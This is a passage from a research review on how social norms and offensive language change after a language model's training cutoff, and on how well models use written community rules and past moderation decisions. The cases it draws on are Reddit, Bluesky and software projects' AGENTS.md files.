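If norms drift in predictable directions, a model could correct an old estimate without seeing any new text. Eriksson and Strimling's moral argument theory offers a reason to expect that they do. It assumes that moral arguments appealing to harm, fairness or liberty resonate with nearly everyone, while those appealing to loyalty, authority or purity resonate with people it calls moral conservatives but not with moral liberals.

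On most issues, arguments about harm, fairness and liberty support one side better than the other. The theory calls this the argument advantage. Researchers measure it by asking people which arguments could support each position, whatever they themselves believe. They then subtract these three kinds of argument's average score for one side from their average score for the other, which gives a number between −1 and 1. In the 2025 study, accepting homosexuality scored 0.57 and accepting lying scored 0.01.

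A small example shows how this produces drift. Suppose 4,000 liberals and 4,000 conservatives are each evenly split on an issue, and everyone hears one argument from a random person. About 1,000 liberals on the disadvantaged side hear an argument for the advantaged side, and about 1,000 on the advantaged side hear the reverse. If the first argument persuades 10% of its listeners and the second only 5%, the advantaged side gains 100 liberals and loses 50. Conservatives find both arguments equally persuasive, so their split stays even. In the next round, though, slightly more than half of the people they talk to hold the advantaged opinion, so conservatives begin to drift toward it too, although nothing outside the conversation has changed. The drift is faster when the advantage is larger or there are more liberals.

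The theory fits past trends well. Across the 33 issues, Strimling and colleagues found a correlation of .63 between argument advantage and the rate of change. In the two smaller sets they had registered in advance, it was .87 and .54. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* reports a correlation of .79 for 35 policies in the United States. The theory's clearest failure is on equal rights for legal immigrants. Arguments from fairness and harm strongly favor these rights, but support for them fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that rising migration changed the question people were answering, and the theory does not account for changing facts.

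Whether arguments cause the trends is less certain. *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, from the Institute for Futures Studies, describes an experiment with 375 Americans in which arguments from care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while those from loyalty and authority persuaded only conservatives. This supports the theory's central assumption, though the theory's main proponents work at the institute. But *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which people arguing about women's bodily autonomy often used claims of harm strategically rather than sincerely. If people pick arguments to fit positions they already hold, an argument advantage may partly result from a trend. The advantage could still help forecast the trend, as long as the two continue to occur together.

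### Could a model extrapolate?

The most direct test is a set of forecasts published before the answers were known. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used data up to 2018 to predict opinion on 102 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. They assumed that the logarithm of the odds of holding an opinion changes by a constant amount each year, and that this amount depends on the opinion's argument advantage. They compared this method with projecting each question's own past trend and with assuming no change.

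The pandemic delayed the next survey to 2021, when it included 60 of the questions. The theory predicted the direction of change correctly for 68% of them, compared with 60% for projected trends. It was no better than projected trends at forecasting the actual level. The typical error, converted from the published squared errors, was about 5.4 percentage points for both, and 5.7 for assuming that nothing had changed. The theory explained 13% of the variance in the changes.

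Strimling and colleagues attribute much of this to two events, the protests after the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol. Opinions about free speech for people who advocate a military takeover moved by roughly 11 points, about twice as much as opinions in general. Leaving out 14 questions connected with the events raises the theory's accuracy on the direction of change to 76% and the variance explained to 39%. But they excluded these questions afterwards, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which ones to leave out. Such events also can't explain every large shift, since opinion on spanking children moved by almost 12 points without one, and the theory anticipated a move of only about 2. The survey had also switched from in-person interviews to an online questionnaire, and its response rate had dropped from 60% to 17%, so some of these shifts may not be real.

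The theory should work better for longer forecasts, because a steady drift accumulates while the effects of single events fade. When the researchers used data up to 2010 to predict opinion in 2018, their method's typical error was 4.5 points, compared with 5.3 for projecting trends and 6.7 for assuming no change. The 2018 results were already available to them, but the test suggests that extrapolation is worth trying for moral issues when a model's information is several years old.

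The theory is less well supported for everyday manners. Eriksson and colleagues argue that noise and aggression count as harm to bystanders, so the theory predicts the American pattern, in which fighting and arguing lost the most acceptance. The global changes fit less well. Americans consider crying almost as loud as talking and far less pleasant, but crying gained more acceptance than any other behavior on the global list, while talking barely changed. Shaming someone who is crying may also be a harm, but a forecaster would have had to choose between the two harms in advance. Strimling also told Nautilus that the process "can't work unless people are actually discussing it", and few people debate the ethics of reading a newspaper at the movies.

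A model that extrapolated would also need to apply the theory, and no study cited here has tested whether one can. Even if one could, the gain would be small for everyday norms that change slowly. With headphones, a perfect forecast over two years would remove only the 0.05 points of error that drift had added. Extrapolation would not help with the software team that stopped criticizing colleagues in public, because a single quarrel changed the norm and no survey of arguments could have predicted it.

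## Errors that arise when expectations have changed since training

When a norm changes after training, a model that still relies on its old estimate of the norm can err in two directions. If the norm has tightened, the model treats as acceptable something that people now mind. An assistant trained on text from 2019 and asked in May 2020 how to welcome visitors might have suggested a handshake without mentioning washing hands afterwards, although people had become much stricter about hand washing. If the norm has loosened, the model treats as unacceptable something that people now accept. An assistant trained on text from around 2000 might tell a new employee to take off her headphones when her colleagues would no longer care.

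Outdated advice is probably harder to recognize as wrong when it is too strict than when it is too lax. A user who follows lax advice may offend someone and hear about it, but nobody complains when a user gives up something harmless.

The measured drift in everyday manners is slow, so it should seldom cause either error. Suppose an assistant warns users against any behavior it rates below 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 9. If a norm has moved by 0.1 points since training, the change makes the advice wrong only if the old estimate was within 0.1 points of 4.5. Errors are more likely where expectations change sharply, and most research on such changes concerns offensive language.

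Some errors that look like outdated knowledge seem to have other causes. To attribute an error to old training text, a study has to show that the model was right before expectations changed and wrong afterward, and few studies do.

### Words that became insults

A word can become offensive while the norm against insulting people stays the same. "Gammon" means ham, but people in Britain began using it as a political insult as well, and a model trained only on the older meaning would not recognize the insult.

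Many such words keep their old meaning too, so a list of banned words cannot deal with them. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, collected 19 English words of this kind, including "snowflake" and "ratchet", with a total of 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. They also report that language models tend to assume a word that is offensive today always was. Besides misreading new text because its knowledge is out of date, a model can therefore misread old text by reading a newer meaning into it. To keep this tendency from distorting their selection, they showed the model only the dictionary definitions of each word, without the word itself.

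*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on how 20 language models cope with changing hate speech. In the first, the models labeled Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 as hateful or not. The researchers scored each year separately using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of posts it labels hateful that actually are. They also calculated F1 for harmless posts. Over the period, most models' scores fell for hateful posts and rose for harmless ones. GPT-4o, the best overall, fell from .76 to .60 on hateful posts. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations between words. They give "gammon" as an example, though they did not test that word separately.

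The yearly scores are weaker evidence for this explanation than they seem. FLAN-T5-small never correctly identified a hateful post, apparently because it labeled every post harmless, yet its score on harmless posts rose from .67 in 2017 to .83 in 2022. When a model labels every post harmless, that score depends only on the share of posts that are harmless. The two scores therefore imply that hateful posts fell from about half of the sample to about 29%.

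That shift alone lowers the scores on hateful posts, because there are fewer of them to catch and more harmless posts to flag by mistake. A model that catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones would score .76 when half the posts are hateful and .63 when 29% are, without any change in its ability or in the language. GPT-4o's .60 for 2022 is only slightly below that. Its training data also ran to October 2023, so even a real decline would not show what happens to a model after its cutoff.

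The second experiment is cleaner, because only one word changes. Di Bonaventura and colleagues used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaced one word with a new expression from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling" or "long covid", and kept the meaning the same. A model that understood the new expression would give both sentences the same label. Six of the 20 models changed their label in more than 10% of pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo did so in 14.9% and GPT-4o in 9.4%. Perspective API, an older moderation tool, changed its label in only 2.9% and was also the most accurate. (Some models never changed their label, but nearly all of those gave every sentence the same one.)

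So a new word can change a model's verdict even when the meaning stays the same. This does not show that the training cutoff had an effect. The researchers looked for signs that models had benefited from seeing some of the material in training and found none, and a changed label could as easily be a correction as a mistake.

Correlations between the models' rankings in these experiments and their rankings on four standard hate-speech benchmarks, which never change, ranged from −.31 to .19, and none was clearly different from zero. The benchmarks correlate only modestly with one another, at .36 on average, so a low correlation with a new test is not very surprising. Still, a developer who has checked a model against a fixed benchmark has learned little about how it handles new vocabulary.

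### Words that a community has reclaimed

Some communities now express pride or affection with slurs that were once used against them, so a filter that deletes every use of those words silences the people it should protect.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general language models and four moderation systems on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the community the slur targets had judged each post, assuming its author was also a member. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −.10 and .30, and nearly all fell below zero on the slur against Black people. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems did better, and both needed definitions in the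 prompt.

WildGuard performed worst, flagging every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so the test fell outside its intended use, but the result still shows that a filter can completely miss a distinction that members of a community make every day.

Outdated training text is a poor explanation for these failures, because people were using all three words in reclaimed ways long before any of these systems existed. Chance and Chang could not determine the cause, but they found that the models' explanations had a much richer vocabulary for the harm a slur does than for how a community uses it.

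Stating the exception in the policy helped only partly, because the model still had to identify which posts it covered. The researchers added a sentence to the policy for ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's estimated probability of a violation then fell by 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses, but it also fell by 6 points for derogatory ones, which made the model more likely to miss real abuse.

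### Telling a model what year it is

Developers often put the date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. This might help a model with outdated knowledge adjust. Van Adrichem and colleagues used two measures to test the narrower question of whether including the date changes the model's sense of the current year.

The researchers estimate a model's associative current year from verb tense. They give the model the words "In 1960 there" and compare the total probability it assigns to "was" and "were" as the next word with the total for "is", "are" and "will". They repeat this for other years. The past forms are far more probable for 1960, and the others are more probable for 2040. The associative current year is the first year for which the past forms are less probable than the others.

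The declarative current year is the year a model gives when asked directly, for example in a request for a story that starts with the current year. The researchers averaged the answers to ten such prompts.

The tense test is a good way to date a model's training text. For 13 models that had only been pretrained, its estimates missed the true cutoff by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia method.

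Next, van Adrichem and colleagues tried to change both the model's stated year and the year implied by its verb tense with one sentence, "The current year is [target year]." They tested 351 target years, from 1900 to 2250, on OLMo2-1B, a small model they had trained with a sentence of this kind in its system prompt. The stated year matched the target in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by verb tense matched in only 1.7%. For a version without this training, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

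The 1.7%, or six of the 351 years, makes the failure look more complete than it would be in practice, because a deployed model usually needs to update by a year or two and never by two centuries. The tense-implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so the prompt could succeed only for the twelve targets in that range, and it did so for about half of them. When the prompt gave 2029, the tense-implied year was 2029, but when the prompt gave 2041, the tense-implied year was 2024.

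Larger models gave mixed results. When the prompt included the target year, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B both stated it every time, but Qwen3.5-27B used a tense that matched the year for 53.3% of targets and Qwen3.5-9B did so for only 1.1%.

Changing the weights did not fix the mismatch either. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo2-1B on text in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. The stated year shifted accurately, but the tense-implied year matched its target in only one of eight models. When they instead edited the weights that link years to tenses, the tense-implied year came within six years of all eight targets, but the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. In experiments on the models' internals, they found a consistent mechanism that picks the tense from the year, but none behind the answers to direct questions. The two tasks did not seem to share a mechanism,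 which may explain the mismatch.

The result concerns verb tense, which is a matter of grammar rather than a social norm, but it shows that a prompt can change what a model states about a subject while leaving related habits from pretraining almost unchanged. So even if a model gives the right year after a developer adds the date to the prompt, its advice on manners may still be out of date. The model might also state a new norm correctly when asked but still write emails that follow the old one.

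The experiments described here don't show that norms resist prompts as strongly as tense does. None of them tested this, and a date gives little information about a norm. An assistant told "It is now 2028" still doesn't know what has changed, but it could act on "This team criticizes work in the open again" without knowing the year. How much weight the assistant should give such a statement against years of older evidence is a separate problem, part of the question of how a model revises what it has learned.

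### Tests against dated surveys

In 2021, Lazaridou and colleagues showed that language models predicted text less accurately the further its date was past the end of their training data. Their study tested word prediction in models that are now long obsolete. Researchers can test social knowledge more directly with surveys repeated over several years, by comparing a model's answers with what people said before and after its training cutoff.

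Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, tested seven models on an annual survey of people who work in security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's computers for attacks. The survey covers staffing, tools, automation and the handling of alerts. The researchers used every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020, for which they found no report. They asked the models to imagine the respondents of a given year and estimate what percentage chose each answer, and they repeated this ten times for each survey year.

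The models matched the survey poorly in every year, and their answers did not follow the changes in what practitioners reported. If the training cutoff were the only problem, a model's answers should match the survey closely until that date and less closely afterwards. The study included GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in 2021, to check for this pattern, but it did not appear. Random variation can't explain the mismatch either, because each model gave much the same answers every time.

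Steady accuracy after the training cutoff is not reassuring, because a model that was already wrong about 2018 has little accuracy left to lose by 2025. Most models similarly fail to recover twenty years of change in everyday norms.

*SocioBench* (2025) found a similar insensitivity to dates in a broader set of surveys. It tested Llama-3.3-70B on seven subjects, each with two survey rounds, mostly about a decade apart. Accuracy on religion was 1.95 percentage points higher for 2018 than for 2008, but accuracy on attitudes to work was 4.9 points lower for the later round. Those rounds also predate the model, so the results show only that it was not generally more accurate on older or newer answers.

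A presidential campaign is a harder test because opinions can change within weeks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a collection of nearly daily predictions from 2024. Models predicted what percentage of voters would tell exit pollsters they had a favorable opinion of Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The paper compares predictions from nine model setups with five polls conducted between July and October.

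All nine models overestimated Harris's favorability. The median prediction was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polling average, and GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo predicted well over 80%. The errors for Trump were mostly between 5 and 10 points, and whether they were too high or too low depended on which poll the researchers used. Many models also repeated the same figure for days at a time, and GPT-4o's prediction for Trump never changed.

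Two findings suggest that outdated knowledge was not the main cause of the models' errors about Harris, although she became a presidential candidate only in July 2024. Models with internet access were not consistently more accurate than those without, and one of the two models closest to the polls on Harris was GPT-3.5-turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models' training text may overrepresent some media and online communities, which newer text from the same sources would not correct. The comparison with the polls is imperfect because the models had to predict what voters would say after the election, while the polls questioned adults or likely voters before it.

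Training models with more computing power may not solve the problem quickly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held et al., 2026) tested how well models could predict individual Americans' survey answers in 2019 from the answers the same people had given since 1986. Accuracy improved with more computing power, but more slowly than on most simulations of opinions and behavior at a single point in time.

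These studies mostly measure practices and opinions rather than norms. The security survey largely records things like which tools a team uses, and the polls record things like what a voter thinks of a politician. Opinions and norms can change independently. Half of an office could change its mind about a candidate in a week without changing whether colleagues may argue about her at lunch. A bitter argument could also lead everyone to drop the subject while keeping their views.

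Neither stating a year in the prompt nor giving the models internet access reliably made their answers current, so these remedies may also fail for norms. The results don't show how large the error on norms would be. To measure that, researchers would have to check whether a model's errors grew on the behaviors whose appropriateness ratings had changed since its training cutoff.

### What people expect of an AI

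Some expectations are missing from older text because the situations they govern did not yet exist when it was written. Before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, few people had seen a language model write a colleague's report or negotiate for a friend, so people had little occasion to judge whether such uses were acceptable.

Open-source projects have begun to write down such expectations. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) covers the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub and 36 other well-known projects and organizations. It reports 281 policies on contributions made with AI, 14.9% of which forbid AI in code contributions. Such policies had first appeared within the previous 18 months. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) sorts 455 rules from 102 communities into four types: bans on AI contributions, and requirements to disclose AI help, to verify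 the result, or to leave critical work to a human. A model trained on earlier discussions would have learned a lot about what makes a code contribution welcome, but not that some projects now require its part in one to be disclosed.

Expectations about AI are also still changing, and not always toward acceptance. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) describes three rounds of a survey about whether using AI counts as cheating. Views on academic theses changed the most, and respondents became slightly less tolerant of private use in the last round. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) reports that PhD researchers accept AI more readily for help with the literature than for writing, analyzing data or designing experiments. According to the paper, some of these boundaries could loosen and others tighten.

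The most precise evidence that people hold an AI to different norms comes from two experiments about money in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026). The first used the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other has to accept the result. In September 2025, 1,153 people in the United Kingdom rated all 11 ways of dividing £10 in whole pounds. About half read that a person made the division, and the rest read that the person had delegated it to a language model.

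Participants could earn an extra £0.50 by choosing the rating that most others in their group chose, which gave them a reason to report what they believed other people found appropriate. Their ratings are therefore closer to Bicchieri's normative expectations than an average of personal attitudes would be. The four possible ratings ran from "very socially inappropriate", which the researchers coded as −1, to "very socially appropriate", coded as 1.

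An equal split received the highest average rating in both groups. But participants rated eight of the 11 splits as less appropriate when they came from a language model.

| Amount given to the other player | Rating for the language model minus rating for a person |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

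Even the equal split lost 0.20 points, so people seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all. But that objection alone would lower every rating by about the same amount, and the most generous splits lost little or nothing. People seem to mind a machine's decision more when it doesn't favor the recipient.

The second experiment used the ultimatum game, in which the other player can reject the offer and leave both with nothing. In October 2025, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. In one group, both players were human. In another, a language model made the offer on a person's behalf, and in a third, a language model decided on a person's behalf whether to accept.

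When the model decided whether to accept an offer, the ratings did not differ significantly from those for a human, so people seem willing to let a machine enforce fairness on someone's behalf. When the model made the offer, participants rated rejecting a stingy one as no more appropriate than usual. They rated rejecting a generous one as more appropriate, by 0.12 points for an offer of six out of ten and by 0.17 for an offer of all ten. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that participants saw these generous offers as unfair to the person whose money the model was giving away.

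An earlier experiment by Borthakur and colleagues found the opposite in people's behavior: participants were less likely to reject generous offers from an AI than from a human. That study observed repeated decisions, whereas Niszczota and Antoniou asked how appropriate a single decision was. Both results can be right, because people may accept money even when they think others would approve of refusing it. Still, the finding on generous offers is not settled. Both newer experiments were also limited to simple games with participants from two rich Western countries.

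A model that applied human norms to itself would get much of this right. It would still recommend the equal split, and it could reject unfair offers as a person would. But it would wrongly expect people to tolerate its other choices as much as they would a person's. The largest gap in the first experiment was 0.21 points, about a tenth of the scale's two-point range. The headphone norm took about twenty years to move that far. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf, who is acting may matter more than several years of change in norms.

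The software team's assistant could have the same difficulty. Even if the team returns to open criticism, its members may accept blunt remarks from one another but resent them from a program. The assistant could not learn this difference from text about how programmers treat each other.

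## Finding and applying a community's written rules

Many groups write down at least some of what they expect, so a model can look up their rules and rely less on its training. Reddit is a good place to study how well this works. The discussion site has more than 100,000 communities, called subreddits, where volunteer moderators write local rules and remove comments that break them. Many of their decisions are public, so researchers can check whether a model that has read the rules makes the same decisions as the moderators.

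### Reddit's rules from 2011 to 2023

Subreddits differ in what they regulate and how strictly. For *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026) collected 10,183 archived copies of rule pages from 2,281 subreddits. They sorted the rules into 12 categories, such as harassment, spam and formatting, and grouped communities with similar mixes of rules. Some communities have almost no rules, some mainly regulate civility, and others mainly regulate whether posts are on topic and correctly formatted. One group has rules that fit no common category, and some of those rules are jokes.

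Rules became more common over the period. In each year from 2011 to 2013, 37% to 51% of the communities new to the archive had minimal rules. From 2016 on, new communities increasingly started with rules on civility or content. Existing communities also tended to add rules, moving to a heavier type of regulation 1,160 times and to a lighter one 796 times. Van Koevering and colleagues call the trend irreversible, which seems too strong when about two in five moves were toward lighter regulation.

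Sudden rewrites matter more than the long trend for a system that looks up rules. The researchers counted 2,691 cases in which at least half of a community's mix of rule categories changed between consecutive archived copies. Rules against off-topic posts and harassment were the most stable, and rules about enforcement changed the most.

These counts are rough. The archive holds an average of only four or five copies of each community's rules, so a change may have happened long before it appears there. The language model that sorted the rules agreed with the human majority on only 67% of a test sample, so it may sometimes have counted a reworded rule as a new kind of rule. Even so, a system would be unwise to rely on a copy that is several years old.

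### One comment in two communities

In r/RoastMe, people post photos of themselves and invite strangers to mock them, so a reply like "You look like a thumb that's worried about its rent" is normal. The same reply to a photo in r/santamonica, a forum for the Californian city, would be an attack on a neighbor. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) also uses r/RoastMe as an example, because the community encourages joking insults about appearance that would break civility rules in most others.

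Before a system can look up local rules, it has to identify the community. It should take the community's name from the platform's record of where the comment appeared, because the same wording can appear in different communities and a user might falsely claim to be in a more permissive one.

Next, the system fetches the community's current rules and some past decisions on similar comments. Subreddits have seven or eight rules on average, which fit easily into a prompt, but they may have thousands of past decisions, so the system has to search those. The usual method turns each comment into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings get similar lists. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, retrieved the five nearest comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decision on each.

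Rules can conflict, so the system needs an order of priority. Reddit's content policy applies to everyone on the platform, and each community adds its own rules. A community can therefore be stricter than the platform but not more lenient. r/RoastMe can permit the joke about the thumb but not a reply that gives the person's home address. When two of a community's own rules conflict, a sensible tiebreaker, borrowed from law, is to follow the more specific one.

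The system then applies the rules to the case. It keeps the comment in r/RoastMe and removes it in r/santamonica, where Rule 2 asks users to disagree "gracefully without personal attacks". *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct decision also depends on whether there is enough evidence. If the two people in r/santamonica are friends and one had asked for a roast, the system can't tell that from the comment alone and should pass the case to a moderator.

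Finally, the system cites the rule it used, with its wording and the date of that version. A moderator who disagrees can then see whether the system fetched the wrong rule or misapplied the right one.

Reddit is now automating part of this procedure. According to The Next Web's *Reddit's new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent* (2026), Rules Hub uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule, and more than 700 communities had tested it by August 2026. Social Media Today reports that moderators choose which rules to automate and what happens to a post that triggers one, and that they can review logs of the results. In *Reddit mods*, Scott cites a moderator who found that the tool could enforce only two of their community's eight rules.

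### How well models apply the text

Kachwala and colleagues measured how accurately models apply rules that are already in the prompt. They collected comments that moderators had publicly said broke a specific rule, and paired each with a comment from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. This produced 13,371 pairs from 1,989 subreddits. The model reads the community's description, all its rules and one comment, then picks either the broken rule or "No rules broken". A model that always picked "No rules broken" would be right 50% of the time.

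OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 57.7% of the time. It picked the correct rule for 43% of the offending comments and cleared 72% of the acceptable ones. Wrongly flagging the other 28% would cause trouble in practice, because most comments are acceptable. *Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that moderators remove about 5% of comments. At that rate, out of 1,000 comments, the model would wrongly flag about 265 of the 950 acceptable ones, so at most 16% of the comments it flagged would break a rule.

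The test is harder than everyday moderation, though. The acceptable comments come from discussions where someone broke a rule, and some of them may be violations that the moderators missed. An answer also counts as wrong if the model correctly flags a comment but names the wrong rule.

GPT-5.2 had the most difficulty with vague rules. Its accuracy was 43% for rules against low-effort comments and 44% for rules on relevance, compared with 69% for civility rules and 63% for rules on self-promotion. Civility rules can be vague too, but their meaning varies less between communities. What counts as "low effort" depends heavily on what a subreddit's moderators have tolerated before.

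When the written rules cannot settle a case, a system can hand it to a person. Mazzoni and Failla tested this with Jev, a model that returns a choice and a confidence score instead of written text. On the same Reddit benchmark, with past decisions added to the rules, Jev judged 53.6% of comments correctly. Its confidence was at least 0.8 on 41% of comments, and it judged 67.6% of those correctly. A moderator would therefore have to review more than half of the comments, and about a third of the decisions left to Jev would still be wrong. The approach worked much better for general standards than for local rules. When Jev sorted posts from the social network Bluesky into safe and unsafe, a simpler task, 72% of its decisions reached the threshold and 94% of those were right.

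Training a model specifically to match comments to rules may also help. *Asking For It* (2025) reports that small models trained this way on data from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, outperformed earlier methods and worked on communities and rules they hadn't been trained on.

### What moderators enforce but don't write down

A model can read a rule correctly and still misjudge a case, because moderators also apply criteria that the written rules don't state. Kim and colleagues looked for these criteria in about 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits removed between May 2016 and March 2017. For 97 of the subreddits, they built a set in which half the comments had been removed and half had stayed up.

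For each subreddit, the researchers trained a small language model to predict whether moderators had removed a comment. During training, they split each comment into two parts at random, and the model scored each part separately and added the scores to make its prediction. Because each part had its own score, the trained model could also score a short phrase alone. The researchers then compared the scores of thousands of phrases across communities.

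The same study also tested whether ChatGPT could predict removals. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed removals and false flags, was .56 with no information about the community. Adding the subreddit's name raised it to .70, but a prompt with the official rules scored only .68. A model trained on the community's own removals reached .81. The averages cover five of the communities where the trained model had a clear lead.

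| Subreddit | ChatGPT with the name | ChatGPT with the rules | Model trained on local removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/churning | .83 | .85 | .97 |
| r/conspiracy | .72 | .80 | .90 |
| r/DIY | .71 | .73 | .83 |
| r/fantasyfootball | .32 | .48 | .82 |
| r/Games | .57 | .70 | .85 |

The rules helped in all five, so they must have hurt in others to bring the average down. Kim and colleagues offer two explanations: ChatGPT already recognizes the most common violations, such as insults and spam, and the official text often doesn't show how moderators apply the more specific rules.

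The comparison probably makes written rules look less useful than they are. In the prompt with the name, the researchers asked whether moderators would delete the comment, but in the prompt with the rules, they asked whether the rules prohibited it. They also fetched the rules through Reddit's API, which, as Kachwala and colleagues note, supplies only the current version. So ChatGPT was probably judging comments from 2016 and 2017 by rules from several years later.

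In r/fantasyfootball, the phrases "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal, which fits a written rule against threads about a user's own team. In r/Games, the names of games and companies predicted removal, and Kim and colleagues found that many of those comments criticized game companies. No written rule clearly forbids this, but they suspect that the moderators thought such comments added nothing to the discussion.

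Many communities also seem to dislike any talk about their moderators. In 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90% of the comments in the data that contained the word "mod". The 90% overstates the chance of removal on Reddit, because half of the comments in the data had been removed, compared with about 5% on Reddit as a whole. Adjusted for this difference, it becomes about 32%, which is still more than six times the usual chance.

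A program that learned this pattern could easily apply it too broadly. Kim and colleagues used chatbots to help write 50 harmless comments containing "mod", and 16 of the 60 trained models they tested flagged all 50. The models' input was only the comment's text, not the surrounding conversation, so a phrase that predicts removal may not be what the moderators objected to.

### Past decisions as precedents

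A system can learn some of these unwritten criteria by reading past decisions alongside the rules. Mazzoni and Failla measured the benefit by testing two models with and without the five most similar past decisions, keeping the rules and possible answers the same. The figures are percentages of comments for which the model picked exactly the right rule, or correctly picked none.

| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, with precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, with precedents |
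|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large subreddits | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| All 1,989 subreddits | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate-speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents helped Jev considerably, while Laya, a similar open-source model, gained little on the Reddit tests. Jev's gain was smaller across all subreddits, probably because about 40% of the test pairs had no past decision to retrieve. The precedents came from the benchmark's training data, which cover only 861 of the 1,989 communities, and each of the other communities supplies one test pair.

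The precedents seem to convey something that the rules' wording does not. When Mazzoni and Failla left out Facebook's written policy and replaced its category names with arbitrary codes, Jev did slightly better from the precedents alone than when it could read the names (52.5% against 50.9%).

But precedents can also make a model flag too many posts that break no rules. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared prompts built on Bluesky's written policy with prompts built on past decisions. In a random sample of posts, Google's Gemma 4 caught 67% of violations with the written policy and 92% with past decisions, but the share of its flags that were correct fell from 42% to 31%.

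Models seem to do best when given both the rules and the reasons behind earlier decisions. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) found that an image-screening system's performance dropped by about 2% without either the policy's definitions or those reasons. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system that decides outcomes directly by a vote over similar past cases, so moderators can correct it by editing its library of cases.

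All of this requires a record. The software team's silence left no decision for a search to find.

### Borrowing from other communities

New communities have no past moderation decisions either, and one solution is to use those of older communities. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained seven small models, which they call experts, each to predict what the moderators of one subreddit would remove. The subreddits included r/AskHistorians, r/politics and r/Games, and each expert learned from 10,000 comments posted in 2016 and 2017.

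When a comment arrives from an unfamiliar community, the system estimates which of the seven communities it most resembles and gives each expert a weight. Each expert votes to keep or remove the comment, and the system combines the votes by simple majority or by adding up the weights. GPT-4o then writes a short explanation for a human moderator. If the experts disagree, it recommends a review in the explanation. In a second version, five experts specialize in kinds of violation, such as incivility or spam, instead of communities.

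Goyal and colleagues tested the system on comments from 30 other subreddits without identifying the subreddit. The best version with community experts had an F1 of .72, and the best with violation experts had .67. A single model trained on all seven communities together had .66, and GPT-4o had .52. The best scores came from simple majority votes, and accuracy generally rose as more experts voted. When all seven community experts have an equal vote, the weights have no effect, so the system is mostly measuring what several large communities have in common rather than finding the one most like the new subreddit.

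A system can score poorly when it uses the wrong community's standards, as happened in versions that relied more on finding a match. One weighting method left 73% of decisions to a single expert and scored only .45 on r/hillaryclinton. Spreading the weights more evenly raised the average over the 30 subreddits from .62 to .67. Scores for the violation experts varied less, staying between .58 and .69, presumably because most communities object to spam and abuse.

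The simplest remedy is to tell the system which community it is in. In Kim and colleagues' tests, telling ChatGPT the community's name alone raised its F1 score by .14, more than any reweighting of the experts did. Borrowing judgment from other communities makes sense only when a community has neither clear rules nor a history of decisions.

### Software projects and rules that change

Coding agents, programs in which a language model writes and runs code, already look up local rules routinely. A project keeps a text file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, and the agent adds the file's contents to the prompt at the start of a session, as *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the median set of instructions is 818 words and that 98.2% contain at least one rule. About half require the agent to verify its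 work before calling it finished.

An agent can still load the wrong file. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that some rule files cover only one part of a project, and that a file named CONVENTIONS.md may be meant for an agent or for human developers. The relevant rule may also be outside the agent's instruction file. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) examined 50 projects, 29 of which had an instruction file for agents. These files mostly explained how to write and test code and contained less about what reviewers require.

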